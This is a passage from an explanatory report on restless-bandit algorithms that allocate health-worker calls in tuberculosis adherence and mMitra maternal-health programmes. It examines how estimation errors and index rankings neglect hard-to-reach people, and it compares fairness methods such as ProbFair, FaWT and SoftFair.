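DecompPI neglects a different group, patients near the end of treatment. It favours patients with months left because a call to them can add more confirmed days. A call to a patient who stops three weeks before the end can add at most 21, however much those weeks matter to her cure. Baek and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how the timing of missed doses affects the outcome.

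Baek and colleagues also excluded about a third of the 5,433 patients in their data from the simulation, so no policy could rank them. These patients had missing information or too few days of records. Some had probably left the service early and might have been the hardest to help.

### When a missed call is not a missed dose

All these policies depend on what patients report. To check 99DOTS, Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Accuracy of 99DOTS*, visited 597 patients in Mumbai, Chennai and Vellore without notice and tested their urine for isoniazid, one of the tuberculosis drugs. Of these patients, 88% tested positive, meaning they had taken a dose in the past two days or so, but only 66% had reported one by phone.

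| | Patients' calls only | With doses entered by health workers |
|---|---|---|
| Taking medicine, and recorded as taking it | 70% | 85% |
| Not taking medicine, and recorded as not taking it | 61% | 39% |
| Recorded as not taking medicine, and really not taking it | 21% | 26% |

The last row matters most to a health worker with a list of silent patients. If she relied on patients' own calls, she would have to contact about ten to find two who had stopped their medicine, because the other eight take their pills without phoning. Killian and colleagues similarly found that, over whole courses of treatment, nearly 15% of patients with a recorded outcome phoned on less than a quarter of days and still finished successfully. These patients were concentrated at certain treatment centres, so local practice may explain much of the pattern.

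The opposite error, recording a dose that the patient did not take, is more dangerous. About four in ten patients who were not taking their medicine had phoned in a dose anyway. When health workers entered doses after speaking to patients, the proportion rose to six in ten, perhaps because people are reluctant to admit that they have stopped. An index policy that relies on these entries would count such a patient as adherent and usually rank her low for a call. Mate, Perrault and Tambe simulated patients who hide missed doses up to 70% of the time, and their index, which allows for false answers, did better than the standard one.

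Calls indicated less accurately for some groups than for others whether patients were taking their medicine. Among patients who were taking it, 99DOTS wrongly recorded 35% of those with HIV as having stopped, compared with 26% of those without. However, all the patients with HIV lived in Chennai or Vellore and all the others in Mumbai, so the difference could be due to the cities. The error was also more common in the last four months of treatment (32%) than in the first two (26%).

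In Uganda, the gap between calls and recorded doses was wider still. *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* reports that the median patient phoned in 58.4% of doses, and that the median rose to 99.4% when doses added by health workers were included. Here too, people with HIV phoned in a smaller share of doses, 50.6% against 63.7% for people without HIV. Neither calls alone nor the combined record is a safe measure of adherence, because calls miss people who take their pills without phoning, and the doses health workers add depend on what patients tell them.

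Not phoning is still some indication that a patient has missed doses. Subbaraman and colleagues found that 19% of patients who had not phoned for three days had a negative urine test, compared with 7% of those who had phoned every day. Asking patients when they last missed a dose worked about as well as tracking their calls. Thomas and colleagues suggest using urine tests in routine care, which would identify people whom both methods miss but would require someone to collect the samples.

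### Patients without a phone

A patient with no phone can't report doses this way. In a Peruvian cohort of 2,584 people with tuberculosis, recruited between 2007 and 2013, 18% had no access to a mobile phone, compared with 7.8% of the general population. Patients without access were poorer and more often short of food, and 29% of them had an adverse outcome, compared with 23% of patients with access, according to *Mobile phone interventions for tuberculosis should ensure access to mobile phones*. By 2016–17 the proportion without access had halved overall, but it was still 18% among the poorest third.

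Some projects have planned for patients without phones. *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care* describes a Tanzanian trial in which clinics that used phone-based medication labels offered anyone without a phone a digital pillbox that records each time it is opened. In Uganda, women often had less access to phones than men, and *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementing a Digital Adherence Technology* recommends low-cost phones for those who need them.

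The accuracy studies miss some of the same people. Of those eligible for Thomas and colleagues' study, 22% did not enrol or were not at home despite repeated visits. True adherence may therefore be lower than 88%, and the phone records may be less complete than they appear.

### Does better adherence mean more cures?

Trials of digital tools suggest that an index policy that raises adherence may not improve treatment outcomes. In a trial with 2,686 patients in China, a digital tool cut non-adherence by 57–64% but had no effect on the main outcome, which included death, treatment failure and loss of contact. In two-thirds of the cases with bad outcomes, the clinic had lost contact with the patient. *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China* suggests that adherence data reached doctors too late, and that doctors often didn't change a patient's care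 after seeing the data.

Mohamed and colleagues combined 34 randomised comparisons of digital tools and found that the odds of successful treatment were 14% higher, with a range from 1% lower to 30% higher. They rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Studies of 99DOTS showed no improvement in short-term outcomes. Apps and video calls that let patients take their pills on camera, either recorded or live, looked more promising. Keheala's result in Nairobi is far better than the 14% average. This may be because people phone its patients, but the trial can't separate the effect of the phone calls from that of the reminders and other services.

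### What the reward leaves out

The tuberculosis simulations mostly count adherent days and weight them equally. Suppose two patients together take their medicine on 288 of a possible 360 days. The standard reward is the same whether both take 80% of their doses or one takes 95% and the other 65%. But the risk rises sharply when a patient misses more than 10% of doses, and only the patient who takes 95% stays within that limit.

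That is an argument for concentrating calls, and Mate, Perrault and Tambe tested a reward that does this. With 100 simulated patients and 20 calls a day, 20 patients took their medicine on more than 90% of days under this reward, compared with fewer than one under the standard index. Average adherence was lower, and patients with middling adherence were worse off.

However, a call with a small chance of bringing back a patient who has stopped treatment could be worth much more than her index implies. She can infect her family and neighbours, and if her strain has become resistant, their infections will be harder to cure. The restless bandit model cannot include this harm because it treats patients as independent. The simulations also leave out relapse, because they end when treatment ends.

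The older rules were a crude way to reach patients who missed doses or stopped responding. India's 2005 guidelines required a home visit after a single missed dose, and in Mumbai and at Keheala, patients who stay silent longer still get more intensive contact. Under an index policy, a patient who doesn't respond to calls may instead get a lower estimated uplift and therefore a lower place on the list.

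## How can poor data hide people who would benefit from a call?

A woman who has just enrolled in mMitra has no listening record, so the system has to estimate her transition probabilities from data on women who enrolled earlier. If those estimates understate the effect a call would have on her, she ranks low on the list even though calling her would raise total engagement. She is then neglected because of a bad estimate, whereas in the three-group example every probability was correct and the hard-to-reach women went without calls because of the objective.

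### How a new enrollee gets an index

For the 2021 field study, Mate and colleagues started with the records of 4,238 women who had enrolled between May and July 2020. They estimated each woman's chance of being engaged the next week without a call, once for weeks when she was listening and once for weeks when she wasn't. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group women with similar pairs of chances into clusters. They then pooled the weekly records within each cluster to estimate its four transition probabilities, two without a call and two with one.

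A new enrollee has no such pair, so the researchers cannot place her in a cluster by her behaviour. Instead, they trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict her cluster from registration details such as age, schooling, income and who owns the phone. She then gets that cluster's four probabilities and two indices.

SAHELI worked in much the same way, with 20 clusters instead of 40. A woman's own listening decided which of the two indices applied each week, but it never moved her to another cluster, so her two indices stayed the same even if she behaved quite differently from the prediction for a whole year.

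### Few past calls, few estimates of what a call does

The clusters reflect behaviour without calls because the programme has plenty of data on that. Every week, it records another week without a call for almost every woman, while only a small minority have ever been called. Mate and colleagues also tried sorting women into many small groups by registration details and estimating all four probabilities for each group, but several groups had very few calls or none. Even among the 40 clusters they eventually used, a few had no data on calls, so the researchers had to assume the uplift for women in those clusters, using "a data imputation heuristic", a rule that supplies a plausible value.

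Data from a handful of calls is not much better than no data for estimating whether calls work. Suppose five women in a cluster once got a call and one of them came back, so the estimated chance of a woman returning after a call is 20%. If the true chance were 70%, a result that poor would turn up about 3% of the time. That is unlikely in any one cluster, but it could easily happen somewhere in a system with dozens of clusters that have had few calls.

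Women who behave alike without calls may also respond differently when they get a call. One woman may have forgotten she enrolled, which a short conversation can fix, while another may never have the phone when the messages come. If both are in the same cluster, the system assigns them the same estimated uplift.

Unanswered calls also complicate the estimates because, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, the women who pick up are not a random selection. If the records count an unanswered attempt as a call, the estimated return rate after a call depends on both how often women answer and how often they return when they do. In the hard-to-reach group, where 5% return without a call, an estimate of 20% could mean that only 23% of the women answered and 70% of those came back. The low index would then be accurate for calls at the usual hours but too low for calls at a time when the women could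 answer.

### How large are the errors?

The 2021 paper reports a typical error of 0.027 for its 40 clusters. This error is the distance between past women's probabilities and the centre of their cluster. Because the women were clustered by those same probabilities, it is little guide to the error for a new enrollee. When the researchers formed clusters from registration details alone, the typical error was about 0.23, and doubling the number of clusters hardly changed it.

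For SAHELI, Verma and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of assigning a woman to a cluster and measured how far the resulting no-call probabilities were from her actual ones. The Gini index in the table measures how unequal the clusters were in size, where 0 means all were the same size.

| Information used to choose the cluster | Average error | Gini index of cluster sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Registration details only | 0.40 | 0.29 |
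| Registration details and first six weeks of listening | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| First six weeks of listening only | 0.38 | 0.57 |

They chose to use only registration details because the errors were similar and this method spread the women more evenly over the clusters. An even spread matters because women in the same cluster and state share an index, so if the top cluster has more members than there are calls available, the system in effect picks among them at random. But an even spread doesn't show that the clusters are accurate, since assigning women to clusters at random would also spread them very evenly, without giving the programme any useful information.

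An average error of 0.40 is very large for a probability. Guessing 0.5 for everyone would give an error of at most 0.5, and an average error of 0.25 if the true values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some of the error probably comes from measurement, because the probabilities treated as a woman's actual ones are frequencies from a limited number of weeks. If she lapsed once and came back the week after, her chance of returning is recorded as 100%.

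Much smaller errors can change who gets a call. If the system wrongly puts a responsive woman from the three-group example in the hard-to-reach cluster, its estimates of her no-call probabilities are off by only 0.05 and 0.20, but her index falls from 0.97 to 0.27 and the health workers stop phoning her. The published errors cover only behaviour without calls. Neither paper gives an error for the effect of a call, for which there is far less data.

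The estimates were evidently of some use, since calling the women on the 2021 index list reduced engagement drops. But that result comes from the women at the top of the list, so it can't show how many women further down would have responded just as well.

Verma and colleagues also removed some women from the training data. In early trials, engagement in some groups rose or fell sharply from one week to the next because of events such as network outages. The researchers therefore left out every group whose average engagement, smoothed over three weeks, changed by more than 20% within a week. This is sensible, because an outage doesn't mean that a woman has lost interest. However, if outages are more common in some places, the data will include fewer women from those places, and new enrollees there will get probabilities based on women with better reception. The system also once produced poor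 results because the format of ARMMAN's stored data had changed.

### How an underestimate keeps itself in place

In the three-group example, the system estimates that 20% of hard-to-reach women re-engage after a call, which gives them an index of 0.27. If the true figure were 70%, their index would be 1.16, the highest of the three groups, and they should be called first. But because their index is 0.27, they get almost no calls, so the system collects very little data that could correct the estimate. Each further week improves the estimates of what these women do without calls, but not the estimate of how many re-engage after one.

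The programme's total would not show the mistake either. With the wrong estimate, 53.0 of the 100 women are engaged in the long run. If the eight weekly calls went to the hard-to-reach women instead, and 70% of them did re-engage after a call, the total would be 53.9, less than one woman more. But engagement among the hard-to-reach would rise from 11% to 50%, while among the responsive it would drop from 60% to 33%.

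Overestimates are easier to catch than underestimates. If the system overrates a group, health workers phone its members, few of them come back, and the next estimate is lower if somebody updates the model. (Verma and colleagues reported that SAHELI had needed no updates in its first months of routine use.) Over time, the remaining errors tend to be the ones that make people look unresponsive.

The problem is worse when the programme can observe a person's state only by contacting her, as in Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's model of treatment adherence. In that model, a patient whom nobody contacts produces no data, whereas mMitra logs everyone's listening and so has data on how women behave without calls.

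A low estimate may also be correct. In *Learn to Intervene*, Biswas, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) examined records from an ARMMAN study in which 1,559 of 3,031 women got a visit from a health worker. Women who had been hearing less than 5% of the messages improved about as often without a visit as with one. The visits went to women with a higher risk of dropping out, so the comparison may understate the effect of a visit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume every woman at the bottom of the list is there by mistake.

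### What a longer history adds

The two-state model ignores everything before the current week, a simplification known as the Markov property. In *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*, Danassis, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested this simplification on mMitra's records by letting the prediction depend on more past weeks. A model with two weeks of history fitted the records about 10% better than a model with one, and a model with seven weeks fitted them 23% better.

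This pattern may come from differences between the women rather than from a long memory in their behaviour. If the researchers pooled everyone's records, as their description suggests, the pattern would appear in a mixed population even if each woman's behaviour satisfied the Markov property. Seven weeks of steady listening would then help predict what a woman does next by showing what kind of listener she is. Either way, her record contains information that SAHELI did not use when assigning her to a cluster.

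Their alternative, the Time-series Arm Ranking Index (TARI), uses a neural network to forecast each woman's listening from her previous eight weeks. It forecasts how many weeks she will stay engaged if she gets one call now, and how many if she gets none. Her index is the first number divided by the second. A woman who would stay engaged for four weeks with a call and one week without it scores 4, while a woman who would stay engaged for twenty weeks with a call and ten without it scores 2, although she gains more weeks. The ratio therefore favours women who are close to dropping out.

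Danassis and colleagues simulated 23 weeks of outreach using the records of 2,252 women, with about 45 calls a week. TARI prevented 90.8% more engagement drops than the Whittle index. It also selected 71.6% of the women at high risk of dropping out for at least one call, while the Whittle index selected 30.4%. In total, the women listened for an extra 16.3 hours, or about 26 seconds each over the 23 weeks.

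The comparison favours TARI in two ways. When a policy departed from what had happened, the outcome came from a second forecasting model of the same general type as TARI's. The Whittle index also had to rely on registration details, so TARI's gain may come from using each woman's own record rather than from dropping the Markov assumption. ARMMAN did not deploy TARI in that study.

TARI would help a woman whose recent listening shows that her registration details were misleading. It would not correct a wrong estimate of a call's effect, because the network learns that effect from past calls too. If the network predicts that a woman will remain disengaged next week with or without a call, both numbers are 1, and she goes to the bottom of the list.

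### Training for better decisions

The remedy that ARMMAN did adopt is decision-focused learning, which the tuberculosis researchers had also used to plan home visits. In the version by Wang and colleagues, the computer predicts each woman's transition probabilities P, calculates the Whittle indices W, derives the policy π that says whom to call, and estimates how much engagement that policy would have produced in past records. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust the prediction model's settings, w:

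$$\frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{dw}=\frac{d\,\text{Eval}}{d\pi}\cdot\frac{d\pi}{dW}\cdot\frac{dW}{dP}\cdot\frac{dP}{dw}$$

A small change in an index usually doesn't affect who is in the top K, so during training Wang and colleagues replaced the strict cut-off with a gradual one that gives each woman a probability of being called. Their method predicted behaviour slightly less accurately than ordinary training but was much better at choosing whom to call. In the later field trial that Verma and colleagues (2026) describe, it prevented about three times as many engagement drops as ordinary training did with the same number of calls.

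The method doesn't gather data on neglected groups. It estimates what a new policy would have achieved by giving more weight to past weeks in which the old policy happened to make the same choices. If the old policy phoned hard-to-reach women one time in a hundred, each of those calls has to count as a hundred, and the estimate becomes very unreliable. If it never phoned them, the method has no calls to reweight. The gradual cut-off makes this worse, because the training signal is strongest for women near the cut-off and almost vanishes for those far below it.

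Verma and colleagues conclude from the project that the quality of decisions should take priority over the accuracy of predictions. The trial supports this for the overall result. But when nobody in a group is phoned, inaccurate predictions about that group have no visible effect on the measured quality of decisions, so training provides no signal to improve them.

### Learning from new calls

The programme can correct its estimate for the hard-to-reach group only by phoning some of its members, but a few calls may be enough if they respond alike. Of ten women who are not listening, about two would come back if the true figure were 20%, and about seven if it were 70%. If the programme settled on 70% when at least five came back and on 20% otherwise, it would be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. If the low estimate was right, the programme would have lost about ten engaged weeks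 by phoning these women instead of responsive ones.

Most methods for learning during a programme need far more calls because they treat each woman separately. Biswas and colleagues proposed making a share of the calls at random and reducing that share over time. This gathers data on everyone, and they proved that it eventually finds the best choices, but only if it tries both actions on every woman in every state again and again. They also warned that a random call may take the place of a call to a patient in critical need.

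Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy*, aim the exploratory calls at the people about whom the programme knows least. Their method keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and computes the index from the most favourable values in that range. The range narrows as observations accumulate. A woman who has had few calls has a wide range and so gets a high index. If the calls don't help, the range narrows and she moves down the ranking. In principle this is what the hard-to-reach group needs, because its low estimate would have little effect on its index until there were enough calls to support it.

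But the ranges narrow very slowly. By the paper's formula, in a programme of 100 women, a probability could still be 30 percentage points above its estimate after 70 calls to the same woman in the same state. In practice each woman gets so few calls that nearly everyone would look equally promising. In tests on populations of 8 or 15, usually with a large share called in each round, the method generally settled after about 600 rounds, which would take more than eleven years at one round a week. *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* (2024) makes the general point that such learning can be impractical in public health, and gives the example of mMitra, which runs for 72 weeks with little feedback.

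### Sharing what one call reveals

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities*, reduce the number of calls needed by letting each call inform the estimates for other women. Their method, BCoR, models the chance that woman i is engaged next week after a call as

$$\Pr(\text{engaged next week})=\Phi\big(x_i\cdot\beta+f(t)+c_i+k_0u_{i0}+k_1u_{i1}\big)$$

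The function Φ turns any number into a probability. The first term depends on her registration details $x_i$, so a call to one woman also changes the estimates for similar women. The second allows behaviour to change over the weeks, and the third is her own departure from the pattern. The last two help predict her response to a call from her behaviour without calls, for which there is plenty of data. They use her behaviour when she is not engaged ($u_{i0}$) and when she is ($u_{i1}$), and their weights, $k_0$ and $k_1$, are estimated from the records.

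In Thompson sampling, the computer each week draws one set of probabilities at random from those that are plausible given the data so far, calculates the Whittle indices from that draw, and selects the women with the highest indices. A group whose response to calls is uncertain will sometimes get a favourable draw and therefore some calls, so the method gathers data on people whom an ordinary index policy would pass over.

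Liang and colleagues tested BCoR in a simulation of 500 women over 40 weeks, using registration details from mMitra and ARMMAN's own estimates of the transition probabilities. A budget of 10 calls a week allowed less than one call per woman over the whole period. BCoR improved engagement by 61% more than the next best method, apparently measured as the gain over random calls. The optimistic index did worse than random calls at every budget they tried, though it recovered over a longer period. In another simulation, where the women had nothing in common that a method could learn from, no method did significantly better than random over the whole period.

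Sharing information between women can also hide a group. Under BCoR's starting assumptions, women with the same registration details typically differ by only about four percentage points in their chance of being engaged after a call. If the hard-to-reach women differed in some way that the registration form doesn't record, the model would predict that they respond much like everyone else with the same details. Its uncertainty about them could then shrink without a single call to any of them. Liang and colleagues say that staff could inspect which characteristics drive the predictions to screen for unfair allocation, but this works only for characteristics on the form. Their results are totals and don't show which women benefited.

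Research on learning during a programme has continued. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025), for instance, deals with behaviour that changes over time. But the field trials in Verma and colleagues' 2026 account of the SAHELI project all used models trained on past records. The methods that would deliberately phone women with uncertain estimates were tested in simulations.

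## What does guaranteeing everyone a minimum share of calls achieve?

A programme can also guarantee everyone a minimum share of the calls, whatever their index, so that it still phones low-ranked people. These calls would reach both the fragile patients in Niño-Mora and Pellitero García's simulation and the hard-to-reach women in the three-group example. The guarantee usually lowers total engagement, by an amount that depends on its exact terms.

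### Three kinds of floor

Herlihy and colleagues describe three possible promises. A programme could guarantee each woman at least one call in every window of ν weeks, or a call in at least a fraction ψ of all T weeks, or a probability of at least ℓ of getting a call each week:

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}}a_{i,t}\ge 1\ \text{ in every window},\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_{i,t}\ge\psi,\qquad \Pr(a_{i,t}=1)\ge\ell\ \text{ in every week}$$

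Suppose the programme lasts 100 weeks and sets each guarantee at one call per ten weeks. With the window, a woman gets a call in every ten-week period. With the long-run fraction, she gets ten calls, but they could all come in the last ten weeks. With the weekly probability, she gets at least ten calls on average, but may have a 35% chance of getting none in any particular ten weeks.

A guaranteed minimum can't require more calls than the program can make. With 8 calls a week for 100 women, the window can't be shorter than 13 weeks, and neither the minimum fraction nor the minimum probability can exceed 0.08. SAHELI had too few calls to guarantee each woman even one, but ARMMAN could have held a lottery. If it had set aside 100 calls a week for a draw among the roughly 4,600 women who joined that week, each would have had about a 2% chance of getting one.

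### Why an index can't promise a call by a deadline

Whether a woman gets a call depends on how many others rank above her, but her Whittle index is calculated without regard to the others. To guarantee her a call by a deadline, the programme has to move her into the top K in time, however high the other women's indices are.

Suppose all 100 women in the three-group example enrol in the same week, and the programme promises each a call within 25 weeks. Keeping that promise takes an average of four calls a week, half the budget. Suppose also that each woman's index jumps in week 25 if she has not yet had a call. About 60 women are still waiting by then, so their indices all jump at once, when only eight calls are available that week. Raising the indices earlier would spread the load, but how early depends on how many other women are waiting, which can't be determined from one woman's own data.

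Herlihy and colleagues considered two such adjustments: withholding the payment for not calling a woman until she has had her call, and raising her reward as the deadline approaches. Each works when applied to one woman but fails when everyone gets the same adjustment. *Optimizing Urban Service Allocation with Time-Constrained Restless Bandits* (2025) applies a similar idea to yearly inspections by adding the time left in each inspection window to the model's states. An establishment's index then rises towards the end of its window, which makes a timely inspection more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

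The programme can still keep such a guarantee if it plans for everyone together, but the best joint plan is hard to find. Herlihy and colleagues expressed the task as an integer programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, but the work needed just to set it up grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### ProbFair: a fixed chance for each person

Herlihy and colleagues therefore chose the weekly probability. Their method, ProbFair, gives each person i a fixed probability $p_i$ of a call in every round, whatever state she is in. The programme sets a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on these probabilities, which must add up to the budget K.

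The next step is to work out how much each person would engage in the long run. In the notation of the three-group example, with $u_0=a_1-a_0$ for the uplift when she is not engaged and $u_1=b_1-b_0$ for the uplift when she is, the share of time she spends engaged is

$$f_i(p)=\frac{a_0+p\,u_0}{1-b_0+a_0+p\,(u_0-u_1)}$$

For a hard-to-reach woman, this share is 11% with no calls, 13% with one call every 15 weeks on average, and 36% with a call every week. ProbFair chooses the probabilities that maximize the sum of these shares within the bounds.

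The best way to divide the calls depends on the shape of the curve. If a call does more for someone who has lapsed ($u_0>u_1$), the curve is concave, so each increase in p adds less than the one before and it is better to spread calls among similar people. If a call does more for someone who is already engaged, the curve is convex and each increase adds more. The best plan gives everyone in this second group either the minimum or the maximum p, with at most one exception. ProbFair separates the two groups, tries many ways of splitting the budget between them, solves for each group and keeps the best combination. Herlihy and colleagues prove that the result can be made as close as the user likes to the best plan of this type.

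Finally, the programme has to turn probabilities into a list of exactly K names. ProbFair uses dependent rounding, which adjusts two people's probabilities at a time, because selecting each person independently would produce too many names in some weeks and too few in others. For example, if two people have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, the method gives the whole 0.8 to the first with probability 3/8 or to the second with probability 5/8, and the other drops out. Each person's overall chance of selection stays the same. Repeating this leaves exactly K people on the list.

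### What the floor cost in simulation

Herlihy and colleagues simulated 180 rounds of 20 calls each for a group of 100 people with random transition probabilities. In the table, a policy's "benefit" is how much it increased engagement compared with making no calls, as a percentage of the index policy's increase.

| Policy | Expected calls guaranteed to each person | Benefit | Distance from equal shares |
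|---|---|---|---|
| Index policy | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| ProbFair, floor 0.056 | 10 | 88.7% | 81.8% |
| Index policy plus one call per 18 rounds | 10 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| ProbFair, floor 0.1 | 18 | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| Index policy plus one call per 10 rounds | 18 | 81.5% | 52.7% |
| Round robin | 36 | 57.0% | 0% |

The floor of 0.1 uses half of all the calls but reduces the benefit by less than a fifth. This is partly because calls made under the floor also do some good, and some go to people the index policy would have chosen anyway.

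The rows with a window show a simpler rule from Prins and colleagues, which schedules each person's guaranteed call at a random time within the window and allocates the remaining calls by index. This rule achieved slightly more benefit than ProbFair, spread the calls more evenly, and guaranteed each person a call in every window, whereas ProbFair guarantees only a probability of being called. Herlihy and colleagues describe ProbFair as competitive with such rules. Its advantage is the proof that it is nearly optimal among plans with fixed probabilities, but a programme choosing on these results would pick the simpler rule.

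The last column is based on the earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to reshape one distribution into another. Under round robin, everyone in this simulation gets 36 calls. For any other policy, let F(j) be the number of people who got j calls. The distance is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{T}\Big|\sum_{j=0}^{h}\big(F(j)-F_{\text{round robin}}(j)\big)\Big|$$

which adds up how far each person is from 36. (The paper prints the absolute value outside both sums, but that would make the distance zero for every policy with the same number of calls.) By a rough conversion, matching round robin would mean giving 68% of the index policy's calls to someone else. With ProbFair it would be 56% at the lower floor and 41% at the higher one. The measure doesn't distinguish between neglecting people who need help and neglecting people who are doing well.

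A guaranteed minimum doesn't prevent the remaining calls from being concentrated on some people. When Herlihy and colleagues increased the share of people with convex curves, ProbFair's calls became more concentrated, with some people near the maximum and others barely above the minimum.

### The cost of ignoring current states

ProbFair gives a woman the same chance of a call whether she is still listening or stopped last week. To measure how much benefit this loses, Herlihy and colleagues ran ProbFair without a guaranteed minimum chance of a call, and it still achieved 97.4% of the index policy's benefit. But the index policy in this comparison also had little current information, because the health worker learns a patient's state only by calling.

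mMitra records every woman's listening each week, and ignoring those records would cost much more. In the three-group example without a floor, ProbFair would give each responsive woman a 20% chance of a call every week. Many calls would go to women who were already listening. About 19.5 of the 40 responsive women would be engaged, compared with 24 under the index policy, and the gain over making no calls would be only 57% as large. A programme with good weekly data should therefore use it to time the calls, including those it makes under the floor.

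### Overriding the index at the last moment

Li and Varakantham guarantee each person at least η calls in any window of L rounds. Their algorithm, FaWT, follows the ordinary Whittle ranking until someone is about to miss her guarantee. It then replaces the lowest-ranked person on the call list with her.

They prove that waiting until the last round is best under certain conditions on the transition probabilities, roughly that a call becomes more valuable the longer the patient goes without one. The proof covers one patient at a time, so it doesn't deal with the case where more than K people reach their deadlines together, which could easily happen in a programme that enrols women in monthly batches. Herlihy and colleagues also report evidence against waiting. With one guaranteed call per 18 rounds, placing those calls at the end of the window achieved 87.4% of the benefit, compared with 90.8%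 when their timing was random.

Li and Varakantham tested FaWT with 100 people ($N$), 10 calls a round ($K$) and two guaranteed calls per person ($\eta$) in each window of $L$ rounds. It did better than random and myopic selection with windows of 30 or 50 rounds, but lost a lot of benefit with a window of 15. The guarantee was impossible to meet in 15 rounds, because it required 200 calls and only 150 were available. Their condition for a feasible floor, $KL>N(\eta-1)$, allows this case, but the budget requires $KL\ge N\eta$. The guarantee uses two-thirds of the calls with a window of 30 rounds and two-fifths with a window of 50.

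The same algorithm can guarantee calls to a region or community instead of to each person. This guarantee takes far fewer calls to meet because a call to any member counts, but the programme could meet it by phoning the same few people each time.

### Shares without a fixed minimum

Some researchers set no minimum and let each person's chance of a call depend on how much it would help. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, require only that a policy never favour one choice over another that would bring more long-term reward. Their algorithm, SoftFair, estimates the gain $\lambda_i$ from calling each person now and picks person i with probability proportional to $e^{c\lambda_i}$. Everyone has nearly the same chance when c is close to zero, and the method approaches a strict ranking by estimated gain as c grows.

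If calling Asha adds 0.7 more engaged weeks than calling Charu, Asha is about four times as likely to be picked first when c = 2, and about 1,100 times as likely when c = 10. Charu's chance is never zero, but it can be so small that she is unlikely to get a call while she is enrolled. Soft fairness therefore ensures that people who would benefit less from a call are never more likely to be picked than people who would benefit more, but it doesn't guarantee hard-to-reach people a minimum share of calls.

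In a simulation of 100 patients with sleep apnoea, who need to use a breathing machine every night, SoftFair achieved 93% of the best policy's benefit. But calling patients at random achieved 79%, so who got the calls mattered less than usual. SoftFair spread the calls about as widely as if it had divided them equally among 72 patients. Myopic selection achieved 98% of the best policy's benefit, but spread the calls about as widely as if it had divided them equally among 14.

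Sood, Jain and Gujar (2024), in *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits*, object that universal floors ignore differences between people and that soft fairness can leave some with hardly any calls. They define a person's merit as her long-run engagement if she always gets a call minus her engagement if she never does:

$$\mu_i=f_i(1)-f_i(0),\qquad \Pr(\text{call to }i)=\frac{g(\mu_i)}{\sum_j g(\mu_j)}$$

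The programme chooses the function g, which must be positive and must not fall as merit rises. The experiments use $e^{3\mu}$. In the three-group example, this function would send 4.8 of the eight calls to responsive women, 2.1 to the hard-to-reach and 1.1 to the self-correcting. As long as calls do no harm, nobody's chance of a call can be less than a twentieth of anyone else's. But the method, like ProbFair, ignores current states, so total engagement would be about 47, compared with 53 under the index policy.

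Sood and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns these shares over time when there is one call per round. With several calls per round, a person of very high merit might need to be called with a probability above 1, so exact proportions may be impossible. "Merit" here also means responsiveness, so hard-to-reach people get smaller shares than responsive ones by design, and people whose uplift is underestimated get even less.

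### Requirements that hold in the long run

A programme that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn them while still giving everyone their minimum share of calls. Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, developed an algorithm for this, Fair-UCRL, which requires that each person get a call in at least a set fraction of rounds. At intervals, it updates the range of plausible probabilities and solves a linear programme for the most favourable ones, with the minimum shares as constraints. A person's index is how often that solution would call her when she is in her current state. The indices take everyone's minimum share into account because they come from one calculation for the whole population.

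The guarantee is weaker than a fixed minimum because a person may get less than her minimum share of calls in the early rounds, when the estimates are poor. With high probability, her total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so her average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Wang and colleagues also assume that a person produces reward only in rounds when she gets a call, whereas in mMitra a woman who listens without a call counts as much as one who listens after getting a call.

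*Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (Zamir and Hou, 2026) returns to indices that each depend on only one person's data. Each person has her own limit on her average penalty. To guarantee her a minimum share of calls, the penalty is set to 1 in every round without a call, so a limit of 0.9 means a call in at least 10% of rounds. Besides the common price of a call, each person has a private bonus for calls, just large enough to meet her requirement. The common price determines the best bonus, so her index can be a single number. This index, called POW, is the highest common price at which calling her is still worthwhile with that bonus.

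The promise concerns a long-run average, not a particular window, so this doesn't contradict the argument about deadlines. Zamir and Hou prove that POW meets everyone's requirement and achieves the best possible reward as the population and the budget grow together, if the population settles at a stable mix and some further conditions hold. In their simulations, which were of wireless networks rather than a health programme, the reward was almost identical to a theoretical upper bound. POW slightly violated some requirements in small networks, but the violations shrank as the networks grew.

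One of those conditions, that some cut-off has exactly K people above it, matters a great deal for two-state models. The three-group example doesn't meet it, because all the hard-to-reach women who are not listening share an index. If the hard-to-reach were the only group with a floor, their bonus could lift all of these women above everyone else, and they would get all eight calls. If everyone had the same floor, all women who are not listening would get the same maximum bonus under the definition, so their order would stay the same and the hard-to-reach would still get no calls. Adding the time since her last call to each woman's state, as Zamir and Hou do in another of their simulations, would help to separate women who share an index.

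| Method | What each person gets | When it holds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbFair | A minimum chance of a call | Every round | 11% of the benefit at a floor of 0.056, 19% at 0.1 |
| FaWT | A minimum number of calls per window | If deadlines don't collide | Large when the window is short |
| SoftFair | A better chance than those who would gain less, but no minimum | Every round | 7% of the benefit in the sleep apnoea simulation |
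| Fairness of exposure | A chance that depends on her merit | After learning, with one call per round | Not measured as lost engagement |
| Fair-UCRL | A minimum share of rounds with a call | On average, after a long time | Reward shortfall per round shrinks towards zero |
| POW | Her own long-run requirement | In very large populations | Almost none in wireless simulations |

### What a floor does for the hard-to-reach group

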